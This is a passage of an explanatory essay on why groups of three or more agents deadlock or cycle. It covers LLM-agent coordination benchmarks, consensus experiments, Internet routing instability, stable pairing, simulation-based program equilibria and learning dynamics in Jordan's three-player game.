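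The formula can lower the score when an agent eats. With five agents and 25 turns, the first meal adds 0.02 for throughput but also makes the meals unequal, which subtracts at least 0.048. Even Claude Opus 4.7, the best performer, lost slightly more for unfairness than it gained for its meals.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari also trained Qwen3-14B on this reward. Its throughput fell from 0.020 to 0.008 and its deadlock rate rose from 87% to 90%. The rise in deadlock amounts to one episode, and this was a single short training run, so the result doesn't show that the reward taught the agents to stop eating. The scores are still enough reason to measure completed work separately from deadlock.

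### Is it the protocol or the model?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude from DPBench that whether agents deadlock depends on the protocol (the rules for who acts and communicates when), not on the model's capability. The Gemini results are good evidence that protocol matters, because the same model that deadlocked nine times in ten stopped deadlocking after its instructions were changed.

The second half of the claim is much weaker. The successful instructions and the extra rounds of messages were tested only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is unknown whether they would also prevent deadlocks with Grok or Claude. The samples are also small, so finding no deadlocks in 20 episodes is compatible with an underlying rate of up to 16%. Under identical rules, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes and Gemini in 90%, a gap too large to be chance.

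The follow-up supports this, since all its models took turns under the same rules and their deadlock rates still ranged from 10% to 87%. It also weakens the idea that taking turns is enough to prevent deadlock. Agents can each take a free fork in turn until the last agent takes the last fork and completes the circle. An agent that took its first fork only when both were free would never complete it. The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable, because the instructions and actions differ, so they don't show whether GPT-5.4 is better or worse than GPT-5.2 at avoiding deadlock.

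In a messier task, Anthropic found that the model generation made a large difference and the instructions for organizing the group made little. Groups of up to 80 Claude agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Some had to form their own teams, some received a list of roles, and some had an agent as chief executive. In the 80-agent groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game, often because they conflicted with other agents' changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes in, mainly because each agent stuck to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got their work accepted.

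The two findings are consistent if protocols work best when someone can write the solution down in advance. A rule about forks completely solves the dining philosophers problem, but telling one agent to be chief executive still leaves the agents to resolve almost every conflict over the code, so the outcome depends on how well they can do that.

### Copies that choose alike

Copies of one model also make identical choices outside the dining philosophers problem. Of 30 agents building games, 18 named their working copy "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, more than half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to one another and build anything impressive. Those working on similar projects hit similar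 problems.

Agents that behave alike can jam a shared system. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Nearly all the agents' activity was wasted, but they weren't deadlocked, since they kept acting and some jobs got through. These figures come from a single run, and Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have handled without the excess requests. It also expects agents in the real world to behave less uniformly, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude.

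*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studies agents that must decide separately whether to use a resource with limited room. If each agent decides at random, independently and with a suitable probability, the number using the resource rarely strays far from the right number. If they all reason the same way from the same history, they all use it or all stay away. A correlation of *ρ* between every pair multiplies the variance of the total by 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*. With *ρ* = 0.5, the variance is multiplied by 1.5 for two agents, 2 for three and 15.5 for thirty. Extra agents don't help here as they do in the dining philosophers problem, where one agent that behaves differently can prevent deadlock, because one such agent does almost nothing to relieve an overloaded resource.

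Newer models may be better at choosing different actions from each other, at least in pairs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told copies of a model that the other players were copies too, then had them play each game once without exchanging messages. A score of 0 matches a Nash equilibrium, 1 is the best joint result and −1 is the worst. Several small open models scored below −0.5 in games where players gain by choosing different actions, but did well in games where the aim was to choose the same one. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly all the two-player games.

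Most of the open models' advantage disappeared in games with four to six agents split into two teams, and it shrank further when each agent had three actions to choose from. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost, so the results don't show whether those models would also struggle in larger groups. None of the games had exactly three players.

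Giving each copy a different label isn't enough by itself to prevent deadlock. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents that had to collect eight balls in ten steps, where a ball counted only if exactly one of them reached for it. Labeling them "Leader" and "Follower" didn't help, and they never finished with randomness turned off. Adding randomness sometimes led them to choose different balls, but it made them worse at a second task in which both had to choose the same ball. Asking each agent to predict the other's choice worked better, but the predictions were right only about 30% of the time when the agents had to choose different balls, compared with over 90% when they had to choose the same one.

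Yuan and colleagues had each agent work out whether a target needs one agent or both, and then use the labels to decide who takes what. This raised the success rate across their benchmark from 71.1% to 99.6%. DPBench's fixed order uses numbers in a similar way.

### Groups that never agree

Agents that are alike should find it easier to agree when they only have to settle on a common answer. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each of 4, 8 or 16 copies of a model a different starting number between 0 and 50. The agents had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of those starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another, and all could see every proposal. They would have agreed almost at once if each had adopted the smallest number proposed.

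Only 41.6% of the groups succeeded. Most of the others ran out of time rather than agreeing on an invalid number. The success rate fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16. The choice of model made a bigger difference, with Qwen3-14B succeeding 67.4% of the time and the smaller Qwen3-8B only 15.8%. Warning Qwen3-14B agents that some members might be malicious cut their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though every agent was honest. Both models are small, so these absolute rates are weak evidence of how often the best current models would succeed.

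Adding real saboteurs to groups of eight honest agents made agreement rarer still, again mostly because discussions stalled. Classical theory guarantees that some method can reach agreement if fewer than a third of the agents are faulty. This covers one faulty agent in a group of four, but not in a group of three. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) shows that language-model agents can fail to agree even when the faulty share is well below that limit. Filtering their proposals with a classical method that discards extreme values restored agreement when every agent could hear every other, and improved it in sparser networks. This is good evidence for using a protocol rather than relying on the agents' own judgement.

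Agreement gets harder when the agents want different outcomes. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) describes a game in which 36 agents must all choose red or all choose blue within 50 rounds. Each agent sees only its neighbours' choices. It earns £0.20 if the group settles on its preferred colour, £0.15 if the group settles on the other, and nothing if the group doesn't agree. GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games. Six older open models reached it in 165 of 2,160 games combined, though they played under partly different conditions.

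Most successful games ended within 30 rounds, while failed games tended to get stuck with the network split into red and blue regions. An agent inside a red region sees mostly red neighbours and has no reason to change. Switching alone also earns an agent nothing unless the group is one move from agreement, so the split is otherwise a Nash equilibrium. The agents are deadlocked even though none of them is waiting for permission or a resource.

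Even for the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, success depended on the structure of the network. In a network of nine tight clusters of four agents, with only sparse links between clusters, its agents never reached agreement without messages. When neighbours could exchange messages, the agents agreed in 18 of 30 games, partly because they passed on news from elsewhere in the network. In a network built around a few well-connected agents, they agreed in 28 of 30 games without messages and all 30 with them.

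More communication didn't help every model, however. When agents in that second type of network could broadcast to everyone, the small Qwen 2.5 3B reached agreement in all 30 games, while the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B failed in all 30. The larger model's agents never sent a message and hardly ever gave up their preferred colour. For another model, Mistral Large, Jones and colleagues added private messages to the broadcasts, and its successes fell from 28 games to 13.

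Someone with the authority to decide could end many of these stalemates. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, list "non-convergence without an arbitrator" among the ways groups fail, and argue that a moderator who only summarises the discussion isn't enough when members have conflicting requirements. In the colour game, an arbitrator could announce "blue", and everyone would be better off than with no agreement.

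An arbitrator can't help if no outcome would satisfy everyone. *LoopBench* (2025) puts agents on rings of 3, 5 or 11 and asks each to pick one of two colours, avoiding the colours of its neighbours. Because the number of agents is odd, at least one pair of neighbours must share a colour, so the agents can only try to keep the number of such pairs low.

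## Conditional choices that leave three agents with no stable outcome

On LoopBench's odd rings, at least one pair of neighbouring agents must clash by sharing a colour. The agents can still settle with a single clash, because each clashing agent already differs from its other neighbour and switching would only replace one clash with another. If each agent reacts to only one neighbour, there may be no stable outcome. The standard example comes from Internet routing.

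### Three routers that never settle

The Internet consists of thousands of independently run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to advertise routes to their neighbours. Each network ranks the routes it receives by its own criteria and may prefer a longer one for business reasons. In *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002) call an assignment of routes stable if every network has the available route it ranks highest, given its neighbours' current routes. They show that some sets of preferences have no stable assignment.

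In *Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence*, Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan (2005) give a three-network version, which they credit to Griffin's team and other earlier researchers. Each network counts as a single router. Each router has a direct link to the destination, but A prefers to go through B if B is using its own direct link. In the same way, B prefers to go through C, and C through A. No other routes are allowed. Suppose A and B start by using their direct links while C goes through A.

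| Step | What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting point | direct | direct | through A |
| 1 | A sees that B is going direct and goes through B | through B | direct | through A |
| 2 | C has lost its route through A and goes direct | through B | direct | direct |
| 3 | B sees that C is going direct and goes through C | through B | through C | direct |
| 4 | A has lost its route through B and goes direct | direct | through C | direct |
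| 5 | C sees that A is going direct and goes through A | direct | through C | through A |
| 6 | B has lost its route through C and goes direct | direct | direct | through A |

After six changes, the routers are back where they began. A different starting point wouldn't help, because no assignment of routes is stable. If A goes direct, C must go through A, so B must go direct, but then A switches to the route through B. If A goes through B, then B must be going direct, which it does only if C isn't. C must then be going through A, which is impossible because A isn't going direct.

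If two routers, A and B, each prefer to reach a destination through the other rather than directly, they have two stable assignments. Either A goes direct and B goes through A, or B goes direct and A goes through B. In both cases, neither router can get a better route by changing its choice alone. Griffin and colleagues call this network DISAGREE.

The two routers can still fail to settle if they always act at the same moment. If both use their direct routes, each switches to going through the other. Those routes then fail because neither router is using its direct route any more, and both switch back. Random delays soon end this, because one router will move first and the other will then have no reason to switch. Delays can't help the three routers, because at every step in the table exactly one router has a reason to change, so different timing couldn't produce a different sequence.

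Griffin and colleagues' own example, BAD GADGET, has three routers in the same kind of ring and a fourth that relays a route between two of them. In their trace, one full round takes nine changes and at one point leaves the fourth router with no route. If the fourth router also has a direct link that it ranks highest, it stops offering the relayed route, and the network has exactly one stable assignment. But if that link fails, the endless switching returns. A group can therefore look stable for a long time because of one option that nobody has noticed is essential.

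It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Griffin and colleagues wrote in 2002 that nobody knew whether conflicting preferences had caused any of the routing instability observed on the Internet.

### Odd and even rings

Each router in the ring goes through the next router if that router goes direct, and goes direct otherwise. Each one therefore does the opposite of the next, and because the ring has an odd number of these reversals (three), no set of choices is stable.

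In the response rings considered here, each agent chooses 0 or 1 and cares only about the next agent's choice. Some agents want to match the next agent, and the others want to differ from it, which makes their links reversed. A resting point is a set of choices that leaves every agent content, which is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

We can look for a resting point by guessing A's choice. C reacts to A, B reacts to C, and A reacts to B, so the guess determines C's choice, then B's, and finally A's. Each reversed link changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. If the number of reversed links is even, we return to the original guess whether it was 0 or 1, so the ring has exactly two resting points. If the number is odd, either guess leads to its opposite, which is a contradiction, so the ring has none.

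| Agents in the ring | No reversed links | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 resting points | none | 2 | | |
| 3 | 2 resting points | none | 2 | none | |
| 4 | 2 resting points | none | 2 | none | 2 |

The last entry in each row is for identical agents in a ring, each of which wants to choose differently from the next. Two such agents have two stable outcomes, in which one chooses 0 and the other chooses 1. Three agents have none, but four have two again because their choices can alternate between 0 and 1 around the ring.

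Two agents can also lack a stable outcome. Matching pennies has one reversed link, as does the ring of gym assistants. If a coin toss decides whether each link is reversed, a ring of any size has a one-in-two chance of having no stable outcome, because the last toss is equally likely to make the number of reversed links even or odd, and an odd number rules out a stable outcome. Unless we know something about what the agents want, adding a third is therefore no more likely to remove a stable outcome than to create one.

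A third agent can, however, make an existing stable outcome harder to reach. When two agents take turns and their ring has an even number of reversed links, either both are satisfied or neither is, and if neither is, a single move by one of them satisfies both. Now suppose that A wants to copy B, B wants to copy C and C wants to copy A. If they start at 0, 1 and 0 and take turns in the order A, B, C, then A changes to 1, B to 0 and C to 1. Each now has the opposite of its starting choice, and three more moves bring them back to 0, 1 and 0. This cycle repeats forever, even though all three would be satisfied if they made the same choice.

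This chase depends on the order of moves. At each point two agents are dissatisfied, and a move by one of them would satisfy both. If one of the two is picked at random to move next, the group settles after two moves on average. Random timing can therefore bring an even ring to a stable outcome, but never an odd one.

Most groups have more links than a single ring. A Boolean network is a network of yes-or-no elements with any pattern of influence. A ring within it is positive if it has an even number of reversed links and negative if it has an odd number. Richard (2015), in *Fixed points and connections between positive and negative cycles in Boolean networks*, builds on Aracena's theorem that a network with no negative ring has at least one resting point and a network with no positive ring has at most one. *Finding the fixed points of a Boolean network* (2020) shows that a network with no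 positive ring has no resting point if some group of its elements influence one another and take no input from outside the group. The simplest such group is an isolated negative ring.

A network with no stable outcome must therefore contain an odd ring. An odd ring doesn't rule out a stable outcome, though, because something outside the ring may settle one member's choice, as the fourth router's direct link does.

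### Three agents that can't pair off

In the routing example, one agent changes at a time, but a similar problem can arise when two agents have to agree to a change. Suppose that four coding agents must split into pairs to review each other's work. A would most like to work with B, B with C, and C with A, and all three put D last. D's preferences don't affect the outcome.

Gale and Shapley, in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962), considered this problem for people choosing roommates. In their definition, which Math Teachers' Circle quotes, a set of pairs is stable if no two people who aren't roommates prefer each other to the roommates they have. There are only three ways to pair four agents:

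- If A is with B, then C is with D. B would rather have C, and C would rather have anyone but D, so B and C leave to work together.
- If B is with C, then A is with D. C would rather have A, and A wants to get away from D, so C and A leave.
- If C is with A, then B is with D. A would rather have B, and B wants to get away from D, so A and B leave, which brings back the first arrangement.

The agent paired with D can always win over the agent that likes it best. The two then form a coalition that leaves out the third member of the ring. Three agents dividing a prize by majority vote can cycle in a similar way.

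The lecture notes *Stable Marriage Problem* contrast this with groups in which every pair must have one member from each of two sides, such as men and women in the traditional version. These groups always have a stable set of pairs. One way to see why is that a ring of possible partners must alternate between the two sides, so it always has an even number of members.

Tan proved in 1991 that odd rings are the only obstacle to a stable pairing. Whatever their preferences, agents can be sorted into pairs, rings and perhaps single agents so that a weaker form of stability holds. Every member of a ring prefers the agent after it to the agent before it, and no two agents in the whole group prefer each other to the agents before them. An even ring can be cut into pairs, such as A with B and C with D, but if any ring has an odd number of members, three or more, no stable pairing exists.

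The odd ring among A, B and C causes instability only when none of its members has a better partner available outside it. Suppose A and D now like each other best. They pair off and neither will leave, so B and C can only pair with each other, and the result is stable.

### Agents that simulate one another

Software agents might try to avoid this kind of chase by working out in advance what the others will do. In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the other players' code and then chooses an action. The interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026) uses the example of two players who can each take $1 or give the other player $3. Each player does better by taking the dollar, whatever the other does, but both do better if both give than if both take.

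One solution is a program that gives only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, both give, and neither can do better with a different program. But an extra space in one copy makes both refuse.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that responds to what the other program does rather than how its code looks. With a small probability *e*, it gives without checking. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies the result. If both players use this program, A may simulate B, which may simulate A, and so on. With *e* = 0 this would never end, because each simulation would need the result of another.

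Any positive *e* is enough to stop the chain. The chance that it continues past *n* programs is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. On average, a chain contains 1/*e* programs, or ten if *e* is 0.1. The last program gives, the one that simulated it copies that choice, and so on back to the start, so both players give. A player that always took the dollar instead would get 1 + 3*e* on average, compared with 3 for giving, so it gains nothing unless *e* is above 2/3. The players can also use different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program also cooperates with programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the other player will.

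Three agents run into trouble if each program stops with probability *e* and otherwise simulates both of the others. Every simulation can now start two more. This is a branching process, the kind of model that mathematicians use to ask whether a family line will die out. Let *h* be the probability that a program eventually halts. It either stops at once or starts two simulations that must both halt, so

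*h* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*h*².

This rearranges to (*h* − 1)((1 − *e*)*h* − *e*) = 0, so *h* is either 1 or *e*/(1 − *e*). The smaller solution is the right one. The chance that the program halts within a fixed number of levels is *e* when no levels are allowed, and it rises as we allow more, but it never exceeds the smaller solution. If *e* is at least 1/2, the smaller solution is 1, so the program is certain to halt. If *e* is below 1/2, the program halts with probability *e*/(1 − *e*), which is 67% for *e* = 0.4 and 11% for *e* = 0.1. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses the same recursion to prove that the program is not certain to halt when *e* is below 1/2.

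When *e* is exactly 1/2, the program is certain to halt, but its average running time is infinite because a few runs are very long. When *e* is above 1/2, a run involves 1/(2*e* − 1) programs on average, or five for *e* = 0.6.

With *N* agents, each program starts an average of (*N* − 1)(1 − *e*) simulations. Halting is certain only if this average is at most 1, which gives the thresholds below.

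| Agents | Others that each may simulate | Values of *e* that guarantee halting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | any above 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 or more |
| 4 | 3 | 2/3 or more |
| 5 | 4 | 3/4 or more |
| 11 | 10 | 9/10 or more |

Unlike in the response rings, the size of the group matters in itself here, and the threshold for *e* rises most when a third agent joins two. Raising *e* solves the problem only by making the agents ignore one another more often. At the threshold, each of three agents ignores the others half the time, and each of eleven ignores them 90% of the time.

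A fix that needs less computation is for each agent to simulate only one of the others. Cooper and colleagues test this on a three-player game in which each player either gives 1 to everyone, including itself, or keeps 2. Each program gives without checking with a small probability *e*, and otherwise picks one of the other two at random and copies it. If one player keeps 2 with probability *q*, each of the others ends up doing so with probability *q*(1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*). The first player gains *q* by keeping 2 but loses 2*q*(1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*) because the others copy it, so it doesn't come out ahead as long as *e* is at most 1/3. The agents could also simulate one another in a ring. Since all of them would be copying, the parity rule says they could settle on either giving or keeping, and the small chance of giving without checking leads them to give.

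Simulating one other agent isn't enough when the response has to target the culprit. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, players 2 and 3 each choose between giving 3 to everyone and keeping 8, while player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. Suppose player 1 simulates only player 2 and finds it keeping the 8. Player 2 may be cheating unprovoked, or it may be retaliating after simulating player 3. Player 1 can't tell which, and if it punishes the wrong player, the 3 goes to the one that cheated.

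Player 1 therefore needs to look at both. A player who keeps the 8 gains 5, but loses 3 if player 1 punishes it and another 3 if the other player stops giving, so the two responses deter cheating only if both are likely. Cooper and colleagues' scheme for this game requires *e* to be below 1/6. With separate random stopping, however, programs that each run two simulations are certain to halt only if *e* is at least 1/2.

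### How shared random numbers help

Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop at the same depth. Every program receives the same long list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program checks the first number. If it is below *e*, the program stops and chooses an action. Otherwise, it removes that number from the list and runs all the programs on what remains. Every simulation at a given depth uses the same number, so they all stop together at the first number below *e*. The list is certain to contain such a number eventually, however small *e* is and however many agents there are.

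Separate coin tosses helped the dining philosophers, but the simulations have to make the same choice about when to stop.

The number of simulations can still be very large. With three agents and *e* = 0.1, the first number below *e* comes after nine others on average. If each program runs all three programs one level down, the ninth level contains 3⁹ = 19,683 simulations. Almost all of them are duplicates, because each level has only three different simulations, or 27 across nine levels. An agent that stores and reuses each result can finish in a reasonable time. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) had earlier solved the halting problem for more than two players with a shared device that gives the same random answer to every program at the same depth.

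If there is no shared list, each agent can give its own private list to the programs it simulates. Its simulations still stop together, but its predictions are less reliable because the real agents are using different lists. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who runs off alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. The other two can prevent this by each hiring a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9, but one lawyer alone has no effect. Deterrence therefore requires two pirates to react to the same offence at the same time. A shared list lets them do this, and full cooperation is then an equilibrium. Without a shared list, each may detect a different part of the cheating, and Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that only simulate one another can't sustain full cooperation.

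Filan finds private randomness more realistic than a shared public source. The method also requires an agent to run the others' code and choose the random numbers they receive. That would be easy with published programs, but a company is unlikely to let its competitors do it with a model it hosts.

### Ways to restore stability

Shared random numbers help agents finish their reasoning, but they can't create a stable outcome in a ring with an odd number of agents. The agents' preferences or options would have to change for one to exist.

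Griffin and colleagues show that routers always reach a stable assignment if their preferences contain no dispute wheel. A dispute wheel is a circle of routers in which each likes a route through the next router at least as much as the route it could use without that router. Without a dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable assignment, and the routers still reach a stable assignment if links fail. The condition is stricter than necessary, because it also rules out some networks that have stable assignments, such as DISAGREE, which has two, and the four-router network with the extra direct link, which has one.

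A common ranking is enough to prevent dispute wheels. Suppose the routers agree on a positive length for every link, and none prefers a longer route to a shorter one. A can prefer going through B only if the link from A to B plus B's direct link is no longer than A's direct link. The same holds for B going through C, and for C going through A. When we add the three conditions, the direct links cancel out, and the links around the ring must have a total length of zero or less. That is impossible because every length is positive, so the three routers can't have circular preferences. A common ranking also solves the pairing problem. If all four coding agents agree on who the best reviewers are, the top two pair off and have no reason to leave, and the other two have nobody else available to pair with.

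The drawback is that agents can no longer have different preferences. Feamster and colleagues studied networks that rank routes independently and can withhold any route from any neighbour. They show that if these networks are allowed to prefer routes even two links longer than the alternatives, they can keep switching routes forever. Guaranteeing stability essentially requires every network to prefer shorter routes.

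Restrictions based on the agents' relationships may be easier to accept. Feamster and colleagues describe rules by Gao and Rexford in which a network classes each neighbour as a customer, a provider or a peer and generally prefers routes through its customers. These rules match common practice and guarantee stability if the whole system of networks also meets certain conditions, but they can interfere with unusual deals. In 2001 the network AboveNet lost its connection to PSINet and bought access to PSINet's customers from a third network, Verio. Under the rules, Verio would have had to treat AboveNet as a full customer and rank its routes accordingly.

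Another option is to let agents divide their choices. *On the Stable Paths Problem* (2010) shows that a fractional version of the routing problem always has a solution. In the three-router ring, each router could send half its traffic directly and half through its neighbour. This split resembles the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, and agents that learn gradually may likewise fail to reach it. Splitting also doesn't work for indivisible choices, such as which of two incompatible designs to build.

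An outside arbiter can end the switching by fixing one agent's choice. If the arbiter makes router C go direct, B goes through C, A goes direct, and neither has a reason to change. C would still switch to going through A if allowed, so the arbiter has to keep enforcing the decision. One router in three still has a better option, just as at each step of the cycle, so the group's preferences are met no better than before. Fixing the choice does avoid the overhead of constant switching, and the arbiter could rotate which router it constrains.

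An arbiter may find it hard to tell whether a large network needs intervention. Griffin and colleagues prove that deciding whether a stable assignment exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. A computer can solve the much easier pairing problem in a number of steps roughly proportional to the square of the number of agents. Network preferences also tend to be private, so an arbiter may lack the information it needs.

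Operators can instead wait for the switching to start and then suppress it. Internet routers can do this with route flap dampening, which holds back routes that change too often. Griffin and colleagues object that this only slows the cycle and doesn't give administrators enough information to find the conflicting preferences that cause it.

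## Why three learning agents can fail to settle where two do

A response ring with an odd number of reversed links has no stable outcome if every agent makes a fixed choice, but by Nash's theorem it still has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. In the equilibrium for the three gym assistants, each tosses a fair coin every week. Agents that don't know this could try to learn it by shifting towards whatever has worked. Two agents can reach the equilibrium this way, at least on average, but three often move further and further from it.

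### Two models of learning

In fictitious play, each player counts what the others have done so far and chooses the best response to those frequencies, as if the others were tossing weighted coins. Let *x*ₜ be the share of the first *t* rounds in which a player chose heads, and let *a* be 1 if it chooses heads in the next round and 0 if it chooses tails. Then

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + (*a* − *x*ₜ)/(*t* + 1).

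The share moves towards the latest choice by a step that shrinks as the record gets longer. The continuous version is d*x*/d*t* = (BR(*x*) − *x*)/*t*, where *x* is the players' shares and BR(*x*) is each player's best response to the other players' shares.

Under the replicator dynamic, players never jump from one action to another. A player gradually raises the probability of actions that pay more than its current average, and lowers the probability of the rest. If *x*ₛ is the probability of action *s*, *U*ₛ is what that action pays against the others' current strategies, and *Ū* is the player's average payoff, then

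d*x*ₛ/d*t* = *x*ₛ(*U*ₛ − *Ū*).

Biologists use the same equation to model evolution, with *x*ₛ as the share of a population that has trait *s*. If the only actions are heads and tails, and *p* is the probability of heads, the equation becomes d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*U*ₕ − *U*ₜ), where *U*ₕ − *U*ₜ is the advantage of heads over tails.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) explain in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that fictitious play and the replicator dynamic are more similar than they look. Suppose each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned so far. In fictitious play, the player takes the action with the highest total. Under the replicator dynamic, the player takes each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to that action's total, so a small lead has only a small effect. Both models assume that players know what they would have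 earned from the actions they didn't take.

### With two players, the averages settle

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies in fictitious play converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Berger later proved the same for two-player games in which one player has only two actions, whether or not they are zero-sum.

But players can keep cycling forever even when their frequencies converge. Suppose Even and Odd use fictitious play in matching pennies. Both start with heads, and each repeats its last choice whenever the other has played heads and tails equally often. They play heads-heads for 1 round, heads-tails for 2, tails-tails for 4, tails-heads for 6 and heads-heads again for 8. Every later run is two rounds longer than the one before but makes up a smaller share of all the rounds played, so each player's overall share of heads approaches 50%.

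The replicator dynamic gives a similar result. The two players' probabilities circle the equilibrium forever without getting closer, but their averages over time converge to it. This is as good as settling if the agents' shared loss depends only on long-run averages, but not if each clash does harm in itself.

### Jordan's three-player game

In 1993, the economist James Jordan published a three-player version of matching pennies. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. These are the same preferences the gym assistants have, so the only equilibrium is again for every player to toss a fair coin, and the players go through the same six-step cycle.

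| Step | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Who wants to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads | heads | 3, to differ from 1 |
| 1 | heads | heads | tails | 2, to match 3 |
| 2 | heads | tails | tails | 1, to match 2 |
| 3 | tails | tails | tails | 3, to differ from 1 |
| 4 | tails | tails | heads | 2, to match 3 |
| 5 | tails | heads | heads | 1, to match 2 |
| 6 | heads | heads | heads | back at the start |

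The table omits only two combinations, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-tails. In both, all three players want to change, and a change by any one of them leads into the cycle.

If the three players use fictitious play with the same rule for ties, their runs last 1, 2, 4, 8, 14, 24, 40 and 66 rounds. The lengths depend on how much old evidence has to be cancelled before a player switches. In the pair, once Even has switched, evidence for its new choice builds up until Odd switches too. Cancelling that evidence takes as long as building it up did, and the players need a clear majority before they switch, so each run is two rounds longer than the last. In the trio, two runs go by before the player being watched switches again. The evidence from both must be cancelled in the next run, so each run is two rounds longer than the previous two combined.

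| Run | Two players: length in rounds | Share of all rounds so far | Three players: length in rounds | Share of all rounds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 38% | 14 | 48% |
| 10 | 18 | 20% | 176 | 40% |
| 20 | 38 | 10% | 21,890 | 38% |

With three players, each run eventually becomes about 1.62 times as long as the one before it (the golden ratio). The latest run always makes up at least 38% of the record, so the averages never settle. Each player's overall share of heads ends up swinging back and forth between about 19% and 81%.

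### Where the outward spiral comes from

The difference is easiest to see in the replicator dynamic near equilibrium. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be the amounts by which each player's probability of heads exceeds ½. A win scores 1 and a loss −1, so if player 1 wants to match player 2, heads has an expected advantage of 4*x*₂ over tails. The replicator dynamic multiplies this advantage by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is player 1's probability of heads. Near equilibrium that factor is about ¼, so d*x*₁/d*t* ≈ *x*₂, and player 1's probability of heads rises whenever player 2 plays heads more than half the time.

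For matching pennies, the two equations are

d*x*₁/d*t* = *x*₂ and d*x*₂/d*t* = −*x*₁.

To find out whether deviations from equilibrium grow, we look for solutions in which *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both proportional to *e*^(*rt*). The equations then become *rx*₁ = *x*₂ and *rx*₂ = −*x*₁, so *r*² = −1 and *r* = ±*i*. The imaginary part of *r* makes the deviations oscillate, and a nonzero real part would make the oscillations grow or shrink. Since the real part is zero, the two players orbit the equilibrium at a constant distance.

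Jordan's game adds one equation:

d*x*₁/d*t* = *x*₂, d*x*₂/d*t* = *x*₃ and d*x*₃/d*t* = −*x*₁.

Now *r*³ = −1. One solution is *r* = −1, which gives a deviation that dies away. The other two, ½ ± 0.87*i*, give an oscillation that grows because their real part is positive. Each turn around the equilibrium takes about 7.3 units of time and leaves the players about 38 times as far from it. The players approach the equilibrium only if they start exactly on the line where *x*₁ and *x*₃ are equal and *x*₂ is their opposite. The slightest error takes them off that line.

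The difference is in the timing. As a deviation travels around the ring, the reversed link flips its direction, which is equivalent to a delay of half a cycle. The players' own delays must supply the other half. With two players, each lags by a quarter of a cycle, so the push on a player is strongest as it passes through the equilibrium and zero when it is furthest away. These pushes cancel over a full cycle. With three players, each lags by only a sixth of a cycle, so the push is still outward when a player reaches its furthest point, and the player goes further each time.

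For *N* players in a ring with one reversed link, the same calculation gives a growth rate of cos(π/*N*). This is 0 for two players, 0.5 for three, 0.71 for four and 0.81 for five, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. Adding the third player makes the largest difference, because it turns a steady orbit into an outward spiral.

### Forgetting as a brake

In the twentieth run of the fictitious play example, one player loses 21,890 times in a row, because thousands of rounds of old evidence outweigh what is happening to it now. A real learner would probably give more weight to recent events. Forgetting acts as damping, a force that pulls each agent back towards indifference. If *b* is the strength of an agent's response and *a* is the strength of the damping, the first equation becomes

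d*x*₁/d*t* = *bx*₂ − *ax*₁,

and the others change in the same way. For two agents, *r* = −*a* ± *bi*. The real part is negative however strongly they respond, so any amount of damping makes them settle. For three agents, the largest real part is −*a* + *b*/2. They spiral outwards once *b* exceeds 2*a*.

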